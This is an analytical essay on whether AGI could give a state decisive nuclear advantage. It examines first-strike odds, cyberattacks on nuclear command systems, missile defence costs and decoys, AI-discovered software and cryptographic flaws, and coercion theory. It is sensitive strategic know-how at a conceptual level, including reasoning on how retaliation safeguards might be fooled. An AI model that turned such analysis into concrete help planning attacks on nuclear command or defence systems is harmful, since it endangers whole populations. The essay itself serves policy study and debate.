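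An attacker can raise the odds of destroying a target by using more weapons. If one missile has a 90% chance of destroying a silo, two have a 99% chance and three a 99.9% chance. But these figures hold only if the missiles fail for unrelated reasons, such as a faulty motor in one of them. If the attacker has the wrong location for a mobile launcher, all three will miss it.

Shared software makes failures less independent. Suppose each target has a 99% chance of being destroyed, and the only possible cause of failure is a single fault in the program that guides every weapon. The chance of destroying all 100 targets is then 99%, compared with 37% in the table. But in the remaining 1% of cases every target survives, and the attacker has started a nuclear war against an intact arsenal. If failures were independent, the attacker would almost never miss more than four or five targets. The table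 can therefore understate both the chance of complete success and how bad a failure could be.

Decoys also make the attacker's failures correlated, in the defender's favour, because a decoy that fools the attacker's AI in one place will probably fool it in others. If the defender's decoys lowered the chance of destroying each of 100 targets from 99% to 95%, and the outcomes were otherwise independent, the chance of destroying all of them would fall from 37% to 0.6%. The attacker might not know about this drop, because it would have estimated its chances from tests against the decoys it knew about.

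Some parts of the operation can be tested in peacetime. A navy that thinks it is tracking a submarine can check whether it was right when the submarine returns to port, and an attacker can use satellites to practise following launchers on exercises. Such tests could make the attacker confident in its sensors. But showing with 95% confidence that a system works 99.9% of the time requires about 3,000 successes in a row. The tests would also have to include the jamming and decoys that the rival was saving for a war, and the attacker could not practise sinking the rival's submarines.

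In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani asks what a president would do if told that an AI knew with complete certainty where all of China's nuclear weapons were. She suspects the president would doubt it. A leader who had watched the same AI make thousands of correct predictions might doubt it less, but those predictions would be about a rival that was not yet trying its hardest to hide its weapons. Pimpale accepts that even a well-executed strike would probably miss some weapons, and he relies on missile defence to stop any that the rival then launches.

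## Cyberattack on military and nuclear command systems

An attacker that could not destroy all of a rival's nuclear weapons might instead stop the launch order from reaching them. Of the possible wonder weapons, both sides of the debate take cyberattack most seriously, because it needs no factories and can stay hidden until it is used. The "splendid first cyber strike" that Mitre described to the US Senate would not be enough for decisive advantage over a nuclear power, because the attacker would also have to disable the rival's nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), which is harder than disabling its conventional forces.

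### What the attack would have to achieve

Conventional command systems gather reports from sensors, help headquarters plan, and carry orders. An attacker does not have to disable all of them. If half of an enemy's air defence batteries lost contact with their radars for two days, the attacker's aircraft could do great damage before the links came back. But the disruption has to come when the attacker's forces are ready to exploit it.

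This timing has been hard to achieve. Cyberattacks played only a modest part in Russia's 2022 invasion of Ukraine, though many experts had expected them to be decisive. Withers (2025), in *Tipping the Scales*, a study for the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), attributes this largely to slow preparation. A sophisticated attack can take months of planning and thousands of hours of skilled work, so the attacker has to choose targets long before knowing which ones will matter. Sulmeyer (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Risk of Strategic Cyberattack*, adds that attackers have struggled to predict what their operations will do. He expects AI to help most with the shortage of experts, which he thinks has limited cyberattacks more than anything else.

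An attack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3) has to meet a much higher standard. According to the 80,000 Hours interview, the American system consists of more than 150 smaller systems, including radars, command centres, radio links and satellites that detect the heat of a missile launch. Disabling some of them might delay retaliation without preventing it.

| What the attacker disables | What it gains | How the victim could still retaliate |
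|---|---|---|
| Warning of an attack | Missiles in silos may not launch in time | Its leaders learn of the attack when warheads land, and order the surviving forces to fire |
| The leaders' ability to decide | Delay and confusion | Successors take over, or commanders follow standing instructions |
| The links to the forces | Surviving weapons receive no order | The order goes by another route, or waits until a link is working again |

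Winter-Levy suggested in the interview that a cyberattack might give an attacker time for a physical attack. Half an hour could be enough to hit missiles in their silos, but it would be almost useless against submarines at sea, since the hunters in Stefanick's calculation needed months to find five of them. The attacker would have to be following the submarines already, or keep them from receiving orders for months.

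Fearon, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, also considers sabotaging the weapons themselves. His example is Stuxnet, a malicious program that damaged centrifuges at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant. Restoring communications would not help a state whose missiles no longer worked. He expects this damage to be temporary too, though repairs could take a long time. The attacker would also have to sabotage several very different kinds of weapon before the rival noticed a fault in any of them.

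### Isolated networks and spare links

The simplest protection is to keep a network physically separate from the internet and other outside networks. Fearon assumes that nuclear weapon systems are already isolated to a significant degree and thinks states could isolate them much more rigorously.

Stuxnet infected an isolated Iranian plant, so isolation is not complete protection. But Withers notes that the operation required years of intelligence collection and custom engineering. The program had to follow a planned sequence of actions with little contact with its makers. A more adaptable AI program could choose its own actions once inside, which may make isolation a weaker defence. It would still have to run on whatever computers the isolated network contained, which might be old and slow.

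A nuclear command system cannot be completely isolated, because orders have to reach submarines and mobile launchers by radio. Fearon would protect these messages with strong encryption and printed tables of random codes that only the sender and receiver have. Suppose a valid order must include the next eight-digit number in the table. A forger who has not seen the table has a one in 100 million chance of guessing it, and greater intelligence does not improve the odds. But people have to print, carry and guard the tables, and a spy can copy them. An attacker could also block orders by disabling the transmitter, which codes do not prevent.

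States protect against that with spare links. Most cyberattacks need only one way in, but an attacker that wants to stop a nuclear launch order must cut every link, because one working link is enough to carry the order. Winter-Levy says that states use different frequencies and software for different links, and that some equipment may not be digital. If a force has six independent links and the attacker has a 90% chance of cutting each, the attacker has only about a 53% chance of cutting all six. Variety matters as much as number, because the chance of cutting them all would be much higher if several links shared the same flawed software.

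Command posts are also hard to destroy. Some are in bunkers about 700 metres underground, deep enough to survive a direct hit from a large nuclear weapon. Others are airborne, and the curvature of the earth limits how far away radar can track them.

### The risks of waiting inside a network

An attacker that breaks into networks to prepare for a war has to stay undetected until the war starts. If it has entered five separate networks, and the owner has a 3% chance each month of discovering each intrusion, the attacker has about a 16% chance of keeping all five secret for a year. Discovering one would probably lead the owner to search the others.

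A cyberattack on a nuclear command system could also start a war. Winter-Levy warns that any apparent attack of this kind could set off a spiral of escalation, because the victim might take it for the beginning of a first strike.

AI could greatly reduce this risk by shortening the wait. Withers describes ordinary cyberattacks as fast to execute but slow to prepare, and expects the largest change when AI can carry out every stage without people. If AI could break into all five networks within a week of the decision to attack, it would have about a 97% chance of staying hidden, assuming the same odds of discovery. Working that quickly might make the AI easier to notice, but the critics' point about long-term access would be much weaker.

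AI would not remove the problem of testing a cyberattack on nuclear command, control and communications (NC3). Winter-Levy notes that an attacker cannot try out its program on the real network, because the test might look like an attack. It has to use a copy, which is only as accurate as its knowledge of a very secret system. AI could build the copy faster and try more attacks on it, but could not fill in details that no spy or sensor had collected. An attacker might rely on such tests before a cyberattack on an air defence network, where failure would mean losing some aircraft, but a failed cyberattack on NC3 could lead to the destruction of its cities.

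Winter-Levy does not think these obstacles settle the matter. He calls cyberattack the most plausible way for AI to threaten a nuclear command system, but also the area of greatest uncertainty. He thinks both vulnerabilities and defences almost certainly exist. Outsiders cannot tell whether the defences outweigh the vulnerabilities, because the evidence is secret.

### Retaliation without a government

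Some states have arranged to retaliate even if an attack kills their leaders or cuts them off from their forces. British missile submarines carry a sealed "letter of last resort" from the prime minister. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Lalwani explained that the submarine's commander follows a procedure to judge whether a nuclear strike has destroyed the country. If it has, the commander opens the letter, which may contain an instruction to launch. Destroying every transmitter in Britain would not prevent the launch, because any order to launch is already on board.

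The Soviet Union built a system called Perimeter, also known as Dead Hand, for the same purpose. Winter-Levy said it was designed to retaliate automatically if it determined that the national leadership had been destroyed. According to David Hoffman's history *The Dead Hand* (2009), a small crew in a deep bunker makes the final decision. Either way, killing the leaders in Moscow would not rule out a retaliatory launch.

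Both arrangements protect better against decapitation than against deception. A British commander opens the letter only after concluding that the country is gone, so an attacker might try to prevent that conclusion by imitating the normal signals from home. The attacker would have to keep this up for as long as the submarine remained dangerous, without knowing everything the commander would check. The attacker also cannot know what the letter says. It might forbid retaliation, but no government could sensibly risk its cities on that possibility.

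A cyberattack could cause the retaliation it was meant to prevent. If a system treats silence from the capital as a sign that the capital has been destroyed, an attacker who cuts off communications makes a launch more likely. Russia's Perimeter system and Britain's letters of last resort therefore make a disabling attack on either country less attractive, but they also make an accident in a crisis more dangerous.

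### Whether AI favours attackers or defenders

In September 2025, Withers judged that AI had so far helped defenders on balance. It can watch a huge network continuously and respond to an intrusion within seconds, and defenders can share what they learn, while attackers have to work in secret. But he gave three reasons why the balance might shift:

- The best AI is becoming expensive to run. A defender may not be able to afford to check all its systems with it, while an attacker can concentrate on a few.
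- Full automation would make attacks fast enough to coordinate with a military operation.
- AI still makes mistakes, and these matter less to an attacker that does not mind collateral damage.

By the following summer, expert opinion was more pessimistic about the near term. *AI Will Elevate Near-Term Cybersecurity Risks* (Galvin, 2026) reports the US National Academies' advice that AI will increase cybersecurity risks at first but could strengthen security in the long run if governments and companies invest in defence.

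These judgements are mostly about hospitals, power companies and ordinary businesses, and they apply less well to nuclear command. Withers' first reason is an example. Suppose, for illustration, that a thorough search by the best AI costs $1 million per system. A company with 10,000 systems would pay $10 billion, but a nuclear power could search 150 systems for $150 million, a small price for protecting its deterrent. A greater difficulty is that fixing a flaw in a satellite or a submarine takes much longer than finding it.

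Lalwani recommends that governments review their nuclear systems for weaknesses that advanced AI could exploit. Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, write that the Pentagon has continued to bring AI into cybersecurity for nuclear command, control and communications, but that nuclear uses of AI have had lower priority than planning, intelligence analysis and office work.

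### A perishable advantage

Richard Danzig, a former Secretary of the Navy, thinks moving first matters a great deal, whichever side AI eventually favours. In ChinaTalk's *Richard Danzig on AI and Cyber*, an interview from July 2025, he called the first mover's advantage "significant but perishable". The first mover can repair its own systems before anyone attacks them. It can also plant hidden means of attack in an opponent's software and use the threat of them as a deterrent.

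Repairing flaws is likely to give a longer-lasting advantage than holding a hidden means of attack, because a repaired flaw stays repaired, although new software brings new flaws. A hidden means of attack lasts only until the opponent finds it or replaces the software. Danzig says that nobody ever definitively wins the contest between attack and defence, and he does not expect AI to change that. His argument is therefore a good reason to hurry, but it gives little support to the idea of permanent victory.

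The leader can lose a cyber advantage in two ways. Rivals may find the same flaws, which ends the leader's monopoly, or potential victims may fix them, which removes the danger. The events of 2026 suggest that rivals often find the flaws within months, and that fixing them can take much longer.

### Software flaws found by AI in 2026

In spring 2026, Anthropic revealed that its model Mythos Preview had, without human help, found critical vulnerabilities in every major operating system and web browser (*Cyberwar's New Frontier*, 2026). A government with sole access to such a model could have kept the flaws secret and used them to attack almost any ordinary computer network.

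Anthropic's lead lasted about five months. In early September, OpenAI said that its Astra model had reached a "critical" cybersecurity threshold and that only trusted testers would have its strongest cyber abilities at first, according to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026). Both companies are American, so this is little evidence of how soon China will catch up. But CSIS's *Making AI Work for Cyber Defenders* reports that most assessments expect China to have similar models in slightly less than a year, if it does not have them already.

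Less advanced abilities are spreading too. *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues, 2026) found that the AI of April 2026 made offensive cyber capabilities much more widely available than the language models of 2025 had. In RAND's earlier study, AI tools had not improved people's performance by a statistically significant amount.

Potential victims were slower to prepare. In late August, more than 100 companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, warned that organisations had only months to prepare for AI-enabled attacks (Axios' *OpenAI, Anthropic issue dire cyber threat warning* (2026)). Mythos therefore gave its developer a short lead over other developers, but everyone else was exposed for longer.

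Repair can be much faster when only one product is at fault and whoever finds the flaw wants it fixed. If researchers used AI to find a critical flaw in a widely used program and reported it privately to the developers, the developers might issue a fix within days, before any attacker knew of the flaw.

If a state found the same flaw first and said nothing, its advantage would last until somebody else's AI found the flaw too. That might not take long if several companies' models were searching the same public code. Nuclear command software is secret, so fewer outsiders can find its flaws, but there are also fewer friendly researchers to report them.

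### Weaknesses in cryptography

The discoveries that came to light in December could have longer-lasting effects. In a joint statement with OpenAI, Anthropic (2026) disclosed that, while testing unreleased models, researchers at each company had independently found weaknesses in cryptographic methods that help keep the internet secure. Because the flaws are in the mathematics itself, users have to switch to different methods. The new post-quantum standards, designed to resist quantum computers, do not have these weaknesses. The companies reported the weaknesses to the US government and are keeping their own methods secret.

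Two companies found weaknesses independently, so a third could probably do the same, and according to the statement, American laboratories are not the only ones. Any monopoly therefore looks short-lived. But the repair will be slow. Even Anthropic and OpenAI expect to finish changing their own systems only in the first half of 2027, several years sooner than they had planned. On December 2 the National Security Agency (NSA) urged the operators of American national security systems to hurry, warning that adversaries were already collecting encrypted messages and that some equipment bought today might be impossible to secure later (DiMolfetta 2026, *NSA urges faster shift to quantum-resistant encryption for national security systems*). If a state learns to break the old encryption, it can read the messages it recorded before its rival switched.

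This case comes closer to a lasting advantage than the software flaws do, but the advantage is mainly in intelligence. US agencies said there was no "immediate and widespread threat" (Caputo, Pantazi and Kay 2026, *The world is not ending*). Reading a rival's messages does not stop its launch orders, and Fearon's printed codes would be unaffected because they do not depend on any mathematical problem being hard.

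The replacement methods might also have weaknesses. In the same week, Anthropic announced a theoretical attack on post-quantum encryption, though independent cryptographers considered the attack impractical. In *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses*, the company had already described how Mythos Preview significantly weakened HAWK, a proposed post-quantum signature scheme, and improved an attack on a simplified version of the widely used cipher AES. Neither result affected systems in use. The cryptographer Matthew Green, quoted in Willison (2026), thinks this is an ideal time for AI to become good at codebreaking, because the world is choosing new standards anyway and can drop the weak ones. Otto (2026), in *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption*, concludes that being able to change methods quickly is safer than trusting any one of them.

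For a time, the US government may have known of encryption weaknesses that its rivals did not. It then issued a public warning, which gave China and Russia a reason to change their encryption too. The United States could hardly have protected its own banks and companies in secret, because they use the same methods as everyone else. A leader with a more digital economy than its rivals may often have to choose between keeping a weakness secret and warning the public, and may give up part of its advantage to protect itself. It would have less reason to disclose a flaw that existed only in a rival's military equipment.

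### What a few months could be worth

A lead of a few months is too short to build a fleet of satellites, but it could be long enough for a cyberattack. The American campaign against Iran in 2026 lasted less than six weeks. If AI cut the time needed to prepare a major cyberattack from months to days, a state could gain a cyber advantage and fight an entire conventional war before losing it.

Fearon concedes that a one-sided cyber capability could greatly help conventional forces for a time. He does not know whether such a capability is realistic, or whether its owner could keep the enemy from learning of it in advance. Evidence from 2026 makes the capability more plausible than it was when he wrote. A victim would probably restore its networks within days or weeks, but by then it might have lost its air force or an island, which could decide the war if the victim had no nuclear weapons.

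A successful cyberattack on a nuclear power's military systems could be dangerous for the attacker. Some satellites and communications links serve both conventional and nuclear forces, so an attack meant only to disrupt conventional forces might look like the start of a disarming strike. The country's leaders would have to judge which it was while the attack limited their information.

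## Missile defence and other ways to deliver a nuclear weapon

If some of a rival's missiles survive a first strike and its leaders manage to order a launch, the leading state can still try to shoot them down. Its defences would face only those missiles that the first strike had missed, but they would have to stop nearly all of them, because each warhead that got through could destroy a city.

### The stages of interception

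In the interview with 80,000 Hours, Lalwani said that a land-based missile takes less than 30 minutes to fly between the United States and Russia or China, travelling through space at about 20 times the speed of sound. The defence has to detect the launch, predict the missile's path and hit it within that time. It can try at three stages:

- In the boost phase the rocket is still burning. It is easy to see and has not yet released its warheads, so one hit destroys everything it carries. But Harrison (2025), in *Golden Dome is a Trillion Dollar Gambit*, notes that this phase can last less than three minutes. After detection and the decision to fire, an interceptor may have only 120 seconds to reach its target.
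- In midcourse the warheads coast through space for most of the flight. The defence has more time, but the missile can release decoys along with the warheads. With no air to slow them down, a light balloon and a heavy warhead follow the same path.
- In the terminal phase the warheads re-enter the atmosphere, where the air slows light decoys and exposes them. Little time remains, and each battery of interceptors can protect only a small area.

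Israel's Iron Dome is a poor guide to this problem because it protects small areas of a small country from short-range rockets. Winter-Levy considers it vastly harder to defend the whole United States against a full Russian or Chinese attack.

### Why the side firing the missiles has the advantage

Winter-Levy recommends the physicist Laura Grego's work on how attackers and missile defences are likely to compete. Grego co-chaired the American Physical Society's *Strategic Ballistic Missile Defense* (2025), which examined the easier task of defending the United States against North Korea. It found that reliably stopping even a few relatively unsophisticated missiles remained a daunting challenge, and that many of the hard problems would probably stay unsolved over the 15 years it considered.

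The United States has 44 interceptors for this purpose, most of them in Alaska. According to Reason's *Trump's 'Golden Dome' Missile Defense Could Cost $3.6 Trillion* (2025), the society put their success rate in scripted tests at 55%. If that rate held in war and failures were independent, firing four interceptors at one missile would give about a 96% chance of stopping it. But at four interceptors per missile, the United States could fire at only 11 missiles, and would have about a 63% chance of stopping them all.

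A nuclear power can make this task much harder by firing many missiles at once and adding decoys that imitate a warhead's heat and radar signature. Its submarines can fire from unexpected directions, and it can attack the defence's radars and satellites. It can also use hypersonic missiles, which manoeuvre in flight. In the volume by Kreps and colleagues, Fearon writes that tracking many such weapons would almost surely become computationally impossible. Like Geist's claim about mobile launchers, this is too strong, because a tracker can ignore most of the possible paths. But if a weapon turns at random in its last minutes, no computer can predict the turn, so the interceptor has to be fast and agile enough to follow it.

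Winter-Levy expects AI to help with missile defence. It could predict trajectories, speed up decisions, and perhaps design lighter and more agile interceptors. It might also learn to tell warheads from decoys, but for that it would need reliable data about a rival's decoys, which the rival has good reason to hide. A rival that knew others were watching its missile tests could even stage them to mislead the AI. Simulations could replace some of the missing data by modelling physical differences, such as how quickly a heavy warhead and a light balloon cool. But the rival can try to design decoys that lack such differences.

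### Interceptors in orbit

Hitting missiles in the boost phase would avoid the decoy problem. Because Russia and China are so large, many of the interceptors would have to wait in orbit, and Pimpale suggests putting tens of thousands there. The idea dates from the 1980s, when the United States planned a similar system called Brilliant Pebbles. FPRI's *Nothing New Under the Golden Dome* (2026) notes that critics questioned how many satellites the system would need and how anyone could launch so many. Commercial rockets have since made launching much cheaper.

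The number of satellites is still a problem. Interceptors in low orbit move constantly, so at any moment most of them are over the wrong part of the earth. Harrison calculates that boost-phase defence needs roughly 1,000 interceptors in orbit for every missile a rival launches in one salvo, compared with two to four for defence from the ground. Fifty thousand interceptors could therefore stop about 50 missiles launched at once. A Russian submarine of the newest class carries 16 missiles, so stopping a full salvo from one that escaped would take about 16,000 interceptors.

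AI could reduce the number of interceptors needed by speeding up detection and the decision to fire. Suppose a missile burns for 180 seconds, and these steps take 60 seconds. If AI cut the delay to 20 seconds, the interceptor would have 160 seconds to fly instead of 120. Its reach would grow by about a third and the area it covered by nearly 80%, so about 560 interceptors per missile might be enough. But the rival could cancel this gain by building rockets that burned out 40 seconds sooner.

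Orbiting interceptors could also strike in midcourse. They would have more time then, and the defence would need fewer of them, but they would face the decoys.

### The American programme and what it might cost

The United States is already trying to build a national missile defence, now known as Golden Dome. President Trump's executive order of January 2025 called for it to defend against every kind of missile attack, including attacks by Russia and China. By late 2026 the immediate aim was much narrower. The Arms Control Association's *Golden Dome to Defend Against Decapitation, Rogue Attacks* (2026) reports that in September the programme's director, General Michael Guetlein, gave priority to defending against attacks by rogue states and "coercive decapitation". The first stage, due in 2028, will mainly connect existing systems. The second, due in 2035, relies on new technology such as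 directed-energy weapons.

The orbiting interceptors were at an early stage. Twelve contractors had passed ground tests, the first of four milestones in a prize competition, and flight tests were to begin in 2027. Congress had provided nearly $25 billion, but funding for 2027 was uncertain because the Pentagon had requested almost all of it through a special budget bill that Senate leaders did not expect to pass. DefenseScoop's *CR not slowing Golden Dome progress, deputy director argues* (2026) reports that a Senate committee instead proposed $9.4 billion through the ordinary budget and demanded an independent cost estimate.

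Cost estimates differ mainly because they are for different systems. The table compares official figures with those for three of the six designs by Harrison, a defence budget analyst at the American Enterprise Institute.

| Source | What the system would do | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Guetlein | The Pentagon's own design | $185 billion over 10 years |
| CBO | Broadly meet the executive order | $1.2 trillion over 20 years |
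| Harrison, ground-based design | Defend the US homeland against long-range missiles | $406 billion over 20 years |
| Harrison, space-based design | Defend against the same threats worldwide | $2.4 trillion over 20 years |
| Harrison, most ambitious design | Defeat salvos of hundreds of missiles, as well as other air attacks | $3.6 trillion over 20 years |

Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States was talking about spending around $3.5 trillion over 20 years on a system that might stop North Korea's missiles but not Russia's. He named no source, but the figure closely matches the cost of Harrison's most ambitious design. If that was his source, Winter-Levy understated what the money would buy, since Harrison scaled this design for salvos of hundreds of missiles. Harrison's figure was also an outside estimate, not a sum the government had proposed to spend. But Harrison supports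 Winter-Levy's main point, concluding that even this system would take nearly two decades to build and would be far from impenetrable.

CBO attributes about 70% of its system's acquisition cost to the space-based interceptors. It also concluded that Russia or China could overwhelm the system and that some missiles would reach their targets (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The Pentagon replies that outsiders do not understand its own design, though it refused to brief CBO on it.

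All these estimates are based on roughly today's engineering costs. If AI made everything ten times cheaper, as Pimpale forecasts, Harrison's largest system would cost $360 billion, less than half of one year's American defence budget. Cost would no longer be the main obstacle, but the shield would still let some missiles through.

### What it costs to stop one more missile

A rival can respond to a shield by building more missiles, so the shield's total price matters less than the cost-exchange ratio, which is how much the leader must spend to counter each dollar the rival spends on missiles. Pimpale imagines the price of an interceptor falling from $10 million to $100,000. If the rival's missiles cost $1 million each, the leader would then spend ten cents per dollar instead of ten dollars.

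This assumes that one interceptor is enough for each missile. At Harrison's ratio of 1,000 interceptors per missile, boost-phase interceptors costing $100,000 each would cost the leader $100 million for every missile added to the salvo. To break even against a $1 million missile, each interceptor could cost no more than $1,000, including its launch. Real intercontinental missiles cost far more than $1 million, which would raise the break-even price proportionally. Even so, Pimpale's figures fit ground-launched interceptors much better than the orbiting ones he proposes.

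Ground-based interceptors have to deal with decoys. If a decoy costs $10,000 and the leader cannot tell it from a warhead, the leader has to fire a $100,000 interceptor at each one. With ten decoys per missile, the two sides spend the same amount. With more than ten, the rival regains the advantage.

| Decoys per missile | Rival spends | Leader spends if it cannot recognise decoys | Leader spends if it recognises 90% of decoys |
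|---|---|---|---|
| None | $1.0 million | $0.1 million | $0.1 million |
| 10 | $1.1 million | $1.1 million | $0.2 million |
| 30 | $1.3 million | $3.1 million | $0.4 million |
| 100 | $2.0 million | $10.1 million | $1.1 million |

Recognising decoys therefore matters as much as the price of interceptors. In the row with 30 decoys, recognising 90% of them saves the leader almost as much as making interceptors eight times cheaper would. But a system that dismisses many objects as decoys will sometimes dismiss a warhead. If it mistook 1% of warheads for decoys, and 40 warheads were on their way, there would be about a one in three chance that it let at least one through without firing at it.

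Proponents can fairly object that the leader does not need a favourable ratio. The United States has an economy fifteen times as large as Russia's, so it could spend ten dollars for every Russian dollar and still use a smaller share of its income. An AI-driven industrial boom would widen that gap. A first strike that destroyed nine-tenths of the rival's missiles would also help. Even $10 million interceptors would then cost only about $1 million for each missile the rival had built, not counting the cost of the strike. However, the leader could not know in advance which missiles would survive, and the survivors might all be on one submarine and arrive together.

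This is also why Russia and China worry about a shield that could not stop a full attack. A modest shield would be far more useful against the few missiles left after a first strike than against a whole arsenal. American policymakers have insisted that their defences are for rogue states and do not threaten the Russian or Chinese deterrent (Sankaran, 2025, *The motivations and unintended consequences of the US pursuit of missile defense*), but a cautious rival has to plan for the possibility of a first strike backed by a shield.

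### Delivery without ballistic missiles

Fearon argues that even a perfect missile shield would not end nuclear deterrence, because a state can deliver a nuclear weapon in other ways. Autonomous underwater vehicles could carry one to a port. A state could also place weapons in advance on the seabed, in distant orbits or inside the rival's territory. Fearon and Winter-Levy point out that Ukraine smuggled drones deep into Russia before using them to attack airfields in 2025, though they carried only conventional explosives.

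Russia has already responded to missile defence in this way. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty, which had strictly limited both countries' defences. In 2018 President Putin unveiled several new weapons designed to evade such defences, including Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear torpedo with a supposed range of thousands of miles. According to Fearon, the American withdrawal appears to have contributed to Poseidon's development. In October 2025 Putin announced a successful test of the torpedo. An article in War on the Rocks warns against dismissing Poseidon and the nuclear-powered cruise missile Burevestnik as political stunts, and predicts that Golden Dome will encourage more weapons of this kind.

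These weapons have serious disadvantages. A torpedo travelling at 100 km per hour would need two and a half days to cover 6,000 km, though retaliation does not have to be fast to deter. It could also threaten only targets near the coast. Weapons placed abroad are more troubling, because their owner could easily lose control of them and their discovery might start a war. They also cannot deter a leader that does not know about them, so the rival would have to reveal that they existed without revealing where they were, which would set off an intensive search.

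Better surveillance might close these routes. An AGI could combine port inspections, undersea sensors, intercepted messages and financial records to notice patterns that no human agency would see. Fearon's comparison with drug smuggling is too favourable to the smuggler. A drug gang can lose many shipments and still make a profit, but a single intercepted nuclear weapon would expose a state's whole scheme. Governments also own few nuclear weapons and guard them closely, so removing one might leave traces.

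But to replace deterrence, surveillance would have to watch every route at once and find weapons put in place before it began, not just make such schemes risky. If a rival had hidden ten weapons and the search had a 95% chance of finding each, it would have only about a 60% chance of finding all ten. The leader would also need to know that none remained, and after finding nine it could not be sure there was no tenth. Fearon does not see how anyone could even estimate the odds without mind control.

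His argument is weaker if a shield appears suddenly. Poseidon was still in testing seven years after Putin unveiled it, so a rival that relied entirely on ballistic missiles could not count on having such a weapon in time. But a national shield would be slow to build and hard to hide. The main danger would be secret software that suddenly let existing interceptors recognise the rival's decoys, though the leader would still have only as many shots as it had interceptors.

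## Whether military superiority would give political control

A state can be far stronger than another and still fail to make it obey. The last premise of the case for decisive advantage is that AGI's first owner could use its military superiority to control what other governments do. This premise is easiest to doubt if the owner's rivals keep some usable nuclear weapons, but it is uncertain even if they do not.

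### Wrestling matches and auctions

In *The Diplomacy of Violence*, Schelling distinguished brute force, where a state takes what it wants, from coercion, where it threatens pain to make someone hand it over. Armies cannot both win because they directly oppose each other's strength. But two states can both hurt each other, and being able to hurt an enemy does little to reduce the harm it can do in return.

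Fearon builds on this in the volume by Kreps and colleagues by comparing conventional wars to wrestling matches and nuclear confrontations to auctions. A nuclear power that is losing on the battlefield can still raise its bid, by increasing the risk of nuclear war or carrying out a limited nuclear strike. The balance of interests then matters at least as much as the balance of power.

A simple formula gives each side's highest bid. Suppose a government can concede, which costs it *V*, or stand firm and accept a probability *p* of a nuclear war that would cost it *L*. Standing firm is the better choice as long as

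*p* < *V* / *L*.

Suppose the American government considers a dispute one-fifth as important as a single American city, and expects to lose 20 cities in a nuclear war. It would accept up to a 1% risk of that war. Its opponent's rulers would lose everything in the war, but they consider the dispute half as important as everything they have, so they would accept up to a 50% risk. A bigger American army or economy would not change either number.

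Real leaders do not calculate so neatly. McDermott stresses that leaders differ in risk tolerance and emotional self-control, so neither side can be sure how far the other will go.

North Korea is the usual example of a weak state that resists pressure from stronger ones. It has 7% of the population of the United States, and Winter-Levy told 80,000 Hours that the United States and South Korea together have a 1,000-fold economic advantage over it. Yet the two countries have not been able to make it give up its nuclear weapons. Fearon suggests that Kim Jong Un cares more about staying in power than any foreign government cares about removing him.

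Nuclear weapons only partly explain North Korea's ability to defy the United States. North Korea could also devastate Seoul, which is close to the border, with conventional weapons, and it resisted American pressure for decades before its first nuclear test in 2006. Still, the case is good evidence that wealth alone does not buy obedience. If AI made the American economy ten times larger, its 1,000-fold advantage over North Korea's would become 10,000-fold. It is hard to see why the larger advantage would succeed where the smaller one failed, unless the money bought a way to disarm North Korea.

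### What an imperfect first strike would be worth

AGI could change the auction by reducing *L*, the damage that the leading state expects to suffer. With AGI, that state might destroy most of a rival's weapons, even if it could not destroy all of them. Nuclear strategists have long disagreed about how much that would be worth.

According to Winter-Levy, most academics hold the assured-destruction view. They argue that if a strike destroyed 90% of Russia's or China's nuclear weapons, the remaining 10% would still devastate the United States, so it makes little difference who has more weapons left. They therefore consider threatening a rival's ability to retaliate dangerous and pointless. The US government has long based its policy on the damage-limitation view, that losing two cities is very different from losing 20. Supporters of this view add that American threats would be more credible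 if an opponent believed the United States could limit the damage.

The formula partly supports them. If the United States expected to lose two cities instead of 20, the highest risk it would accept in the example would rise from 1% to 10%. It would then outbid an opponent willing to accept 5%, but not rulers fighting for their survival who would accept 50%. Damage limitation would therefore help most in disputes that neither side considers vital. It is a much weaker reason to launch an unprovoked attack, because few gains would justify losing two cities.

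The two camps have also argued over whether damage limitation is possible against China. In *Should the United States Reject MAD?*, Glaser and Fetter (2016) called it technologically infeasible and argued that pursuing it would add nothing to the American deterrent while increasing the risk of nuclear escalation in a crisis. Green and Long replied that damage limitation was far more plausible in an extended arms race than Glaser and Fetter claimed, and could make a vital contribution to American strategy. Talmadge (2019) notes that the United States has long resisted acknowledging mutual vulnerability with China, but warns against reading American interest in damage limitation as a sign of intent to start a nuclear war.

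AGI makes this old dispute more important. Both camps can agree that a first strike would be a disaster as long as it would leave the rival with hundreds of warheads. If AI could reduce that number to five, they would disagree about whether deterrence still held. How close an attacker could get to five depends on the size of the rival's arsenal.

| Warheads before the strike | Left if the strike destroys 90% | Left if the strike destroys 99% |
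|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 100 | 10 |
| 300 | 30 | 3 |
| 50 | 5 | 0 or 1 |

The same capability might nearly disarm a small nuclear power and still leave a large one able to destroy many cities. AGI's first owner might therefore escape North Korea's deterrent long before Russia's. Fearon's argument covers only states whose forces could survive a first strike, and North Korea may find it harder than most to keep such a force if AI makes its launchers easier to find.

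In his longer essay, Pimpale writes that a state has decisive advantage if it can disarm all others without suffering "unacceptable damage" in return. Winter-Levy points out that technical analysis cannot determine how much damage is unacceptable, because that depends on the stakes and the leaders. Two experts could therefore agree on exactly what an AI-enabled strike would do and still disagree about whether it gave decisive advantage.

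### Whether leaders would act

A leader considering a first strike has to weigh the gain against the chance of failure. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) derives the condition for attacking. Let π be the probability that the strike disarms the rival, and *D* the damage from retaliation if it does not. Leaving out a fixed cost, the strike is worthwhile only if the gain is greater than

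(1 − π)*D* / π.

With a 90% chance of success, the gain has to be worth more than a ninth of *D*. With a 99% chance, a ninety-ninth is enough. A very reliable strike could thus tempt a leader who had only a modest reason to attack. (The paper itself assumes that AGI would let its owner dominate everyone else without fear of retaliation, so it cannot help to show that this is true.)

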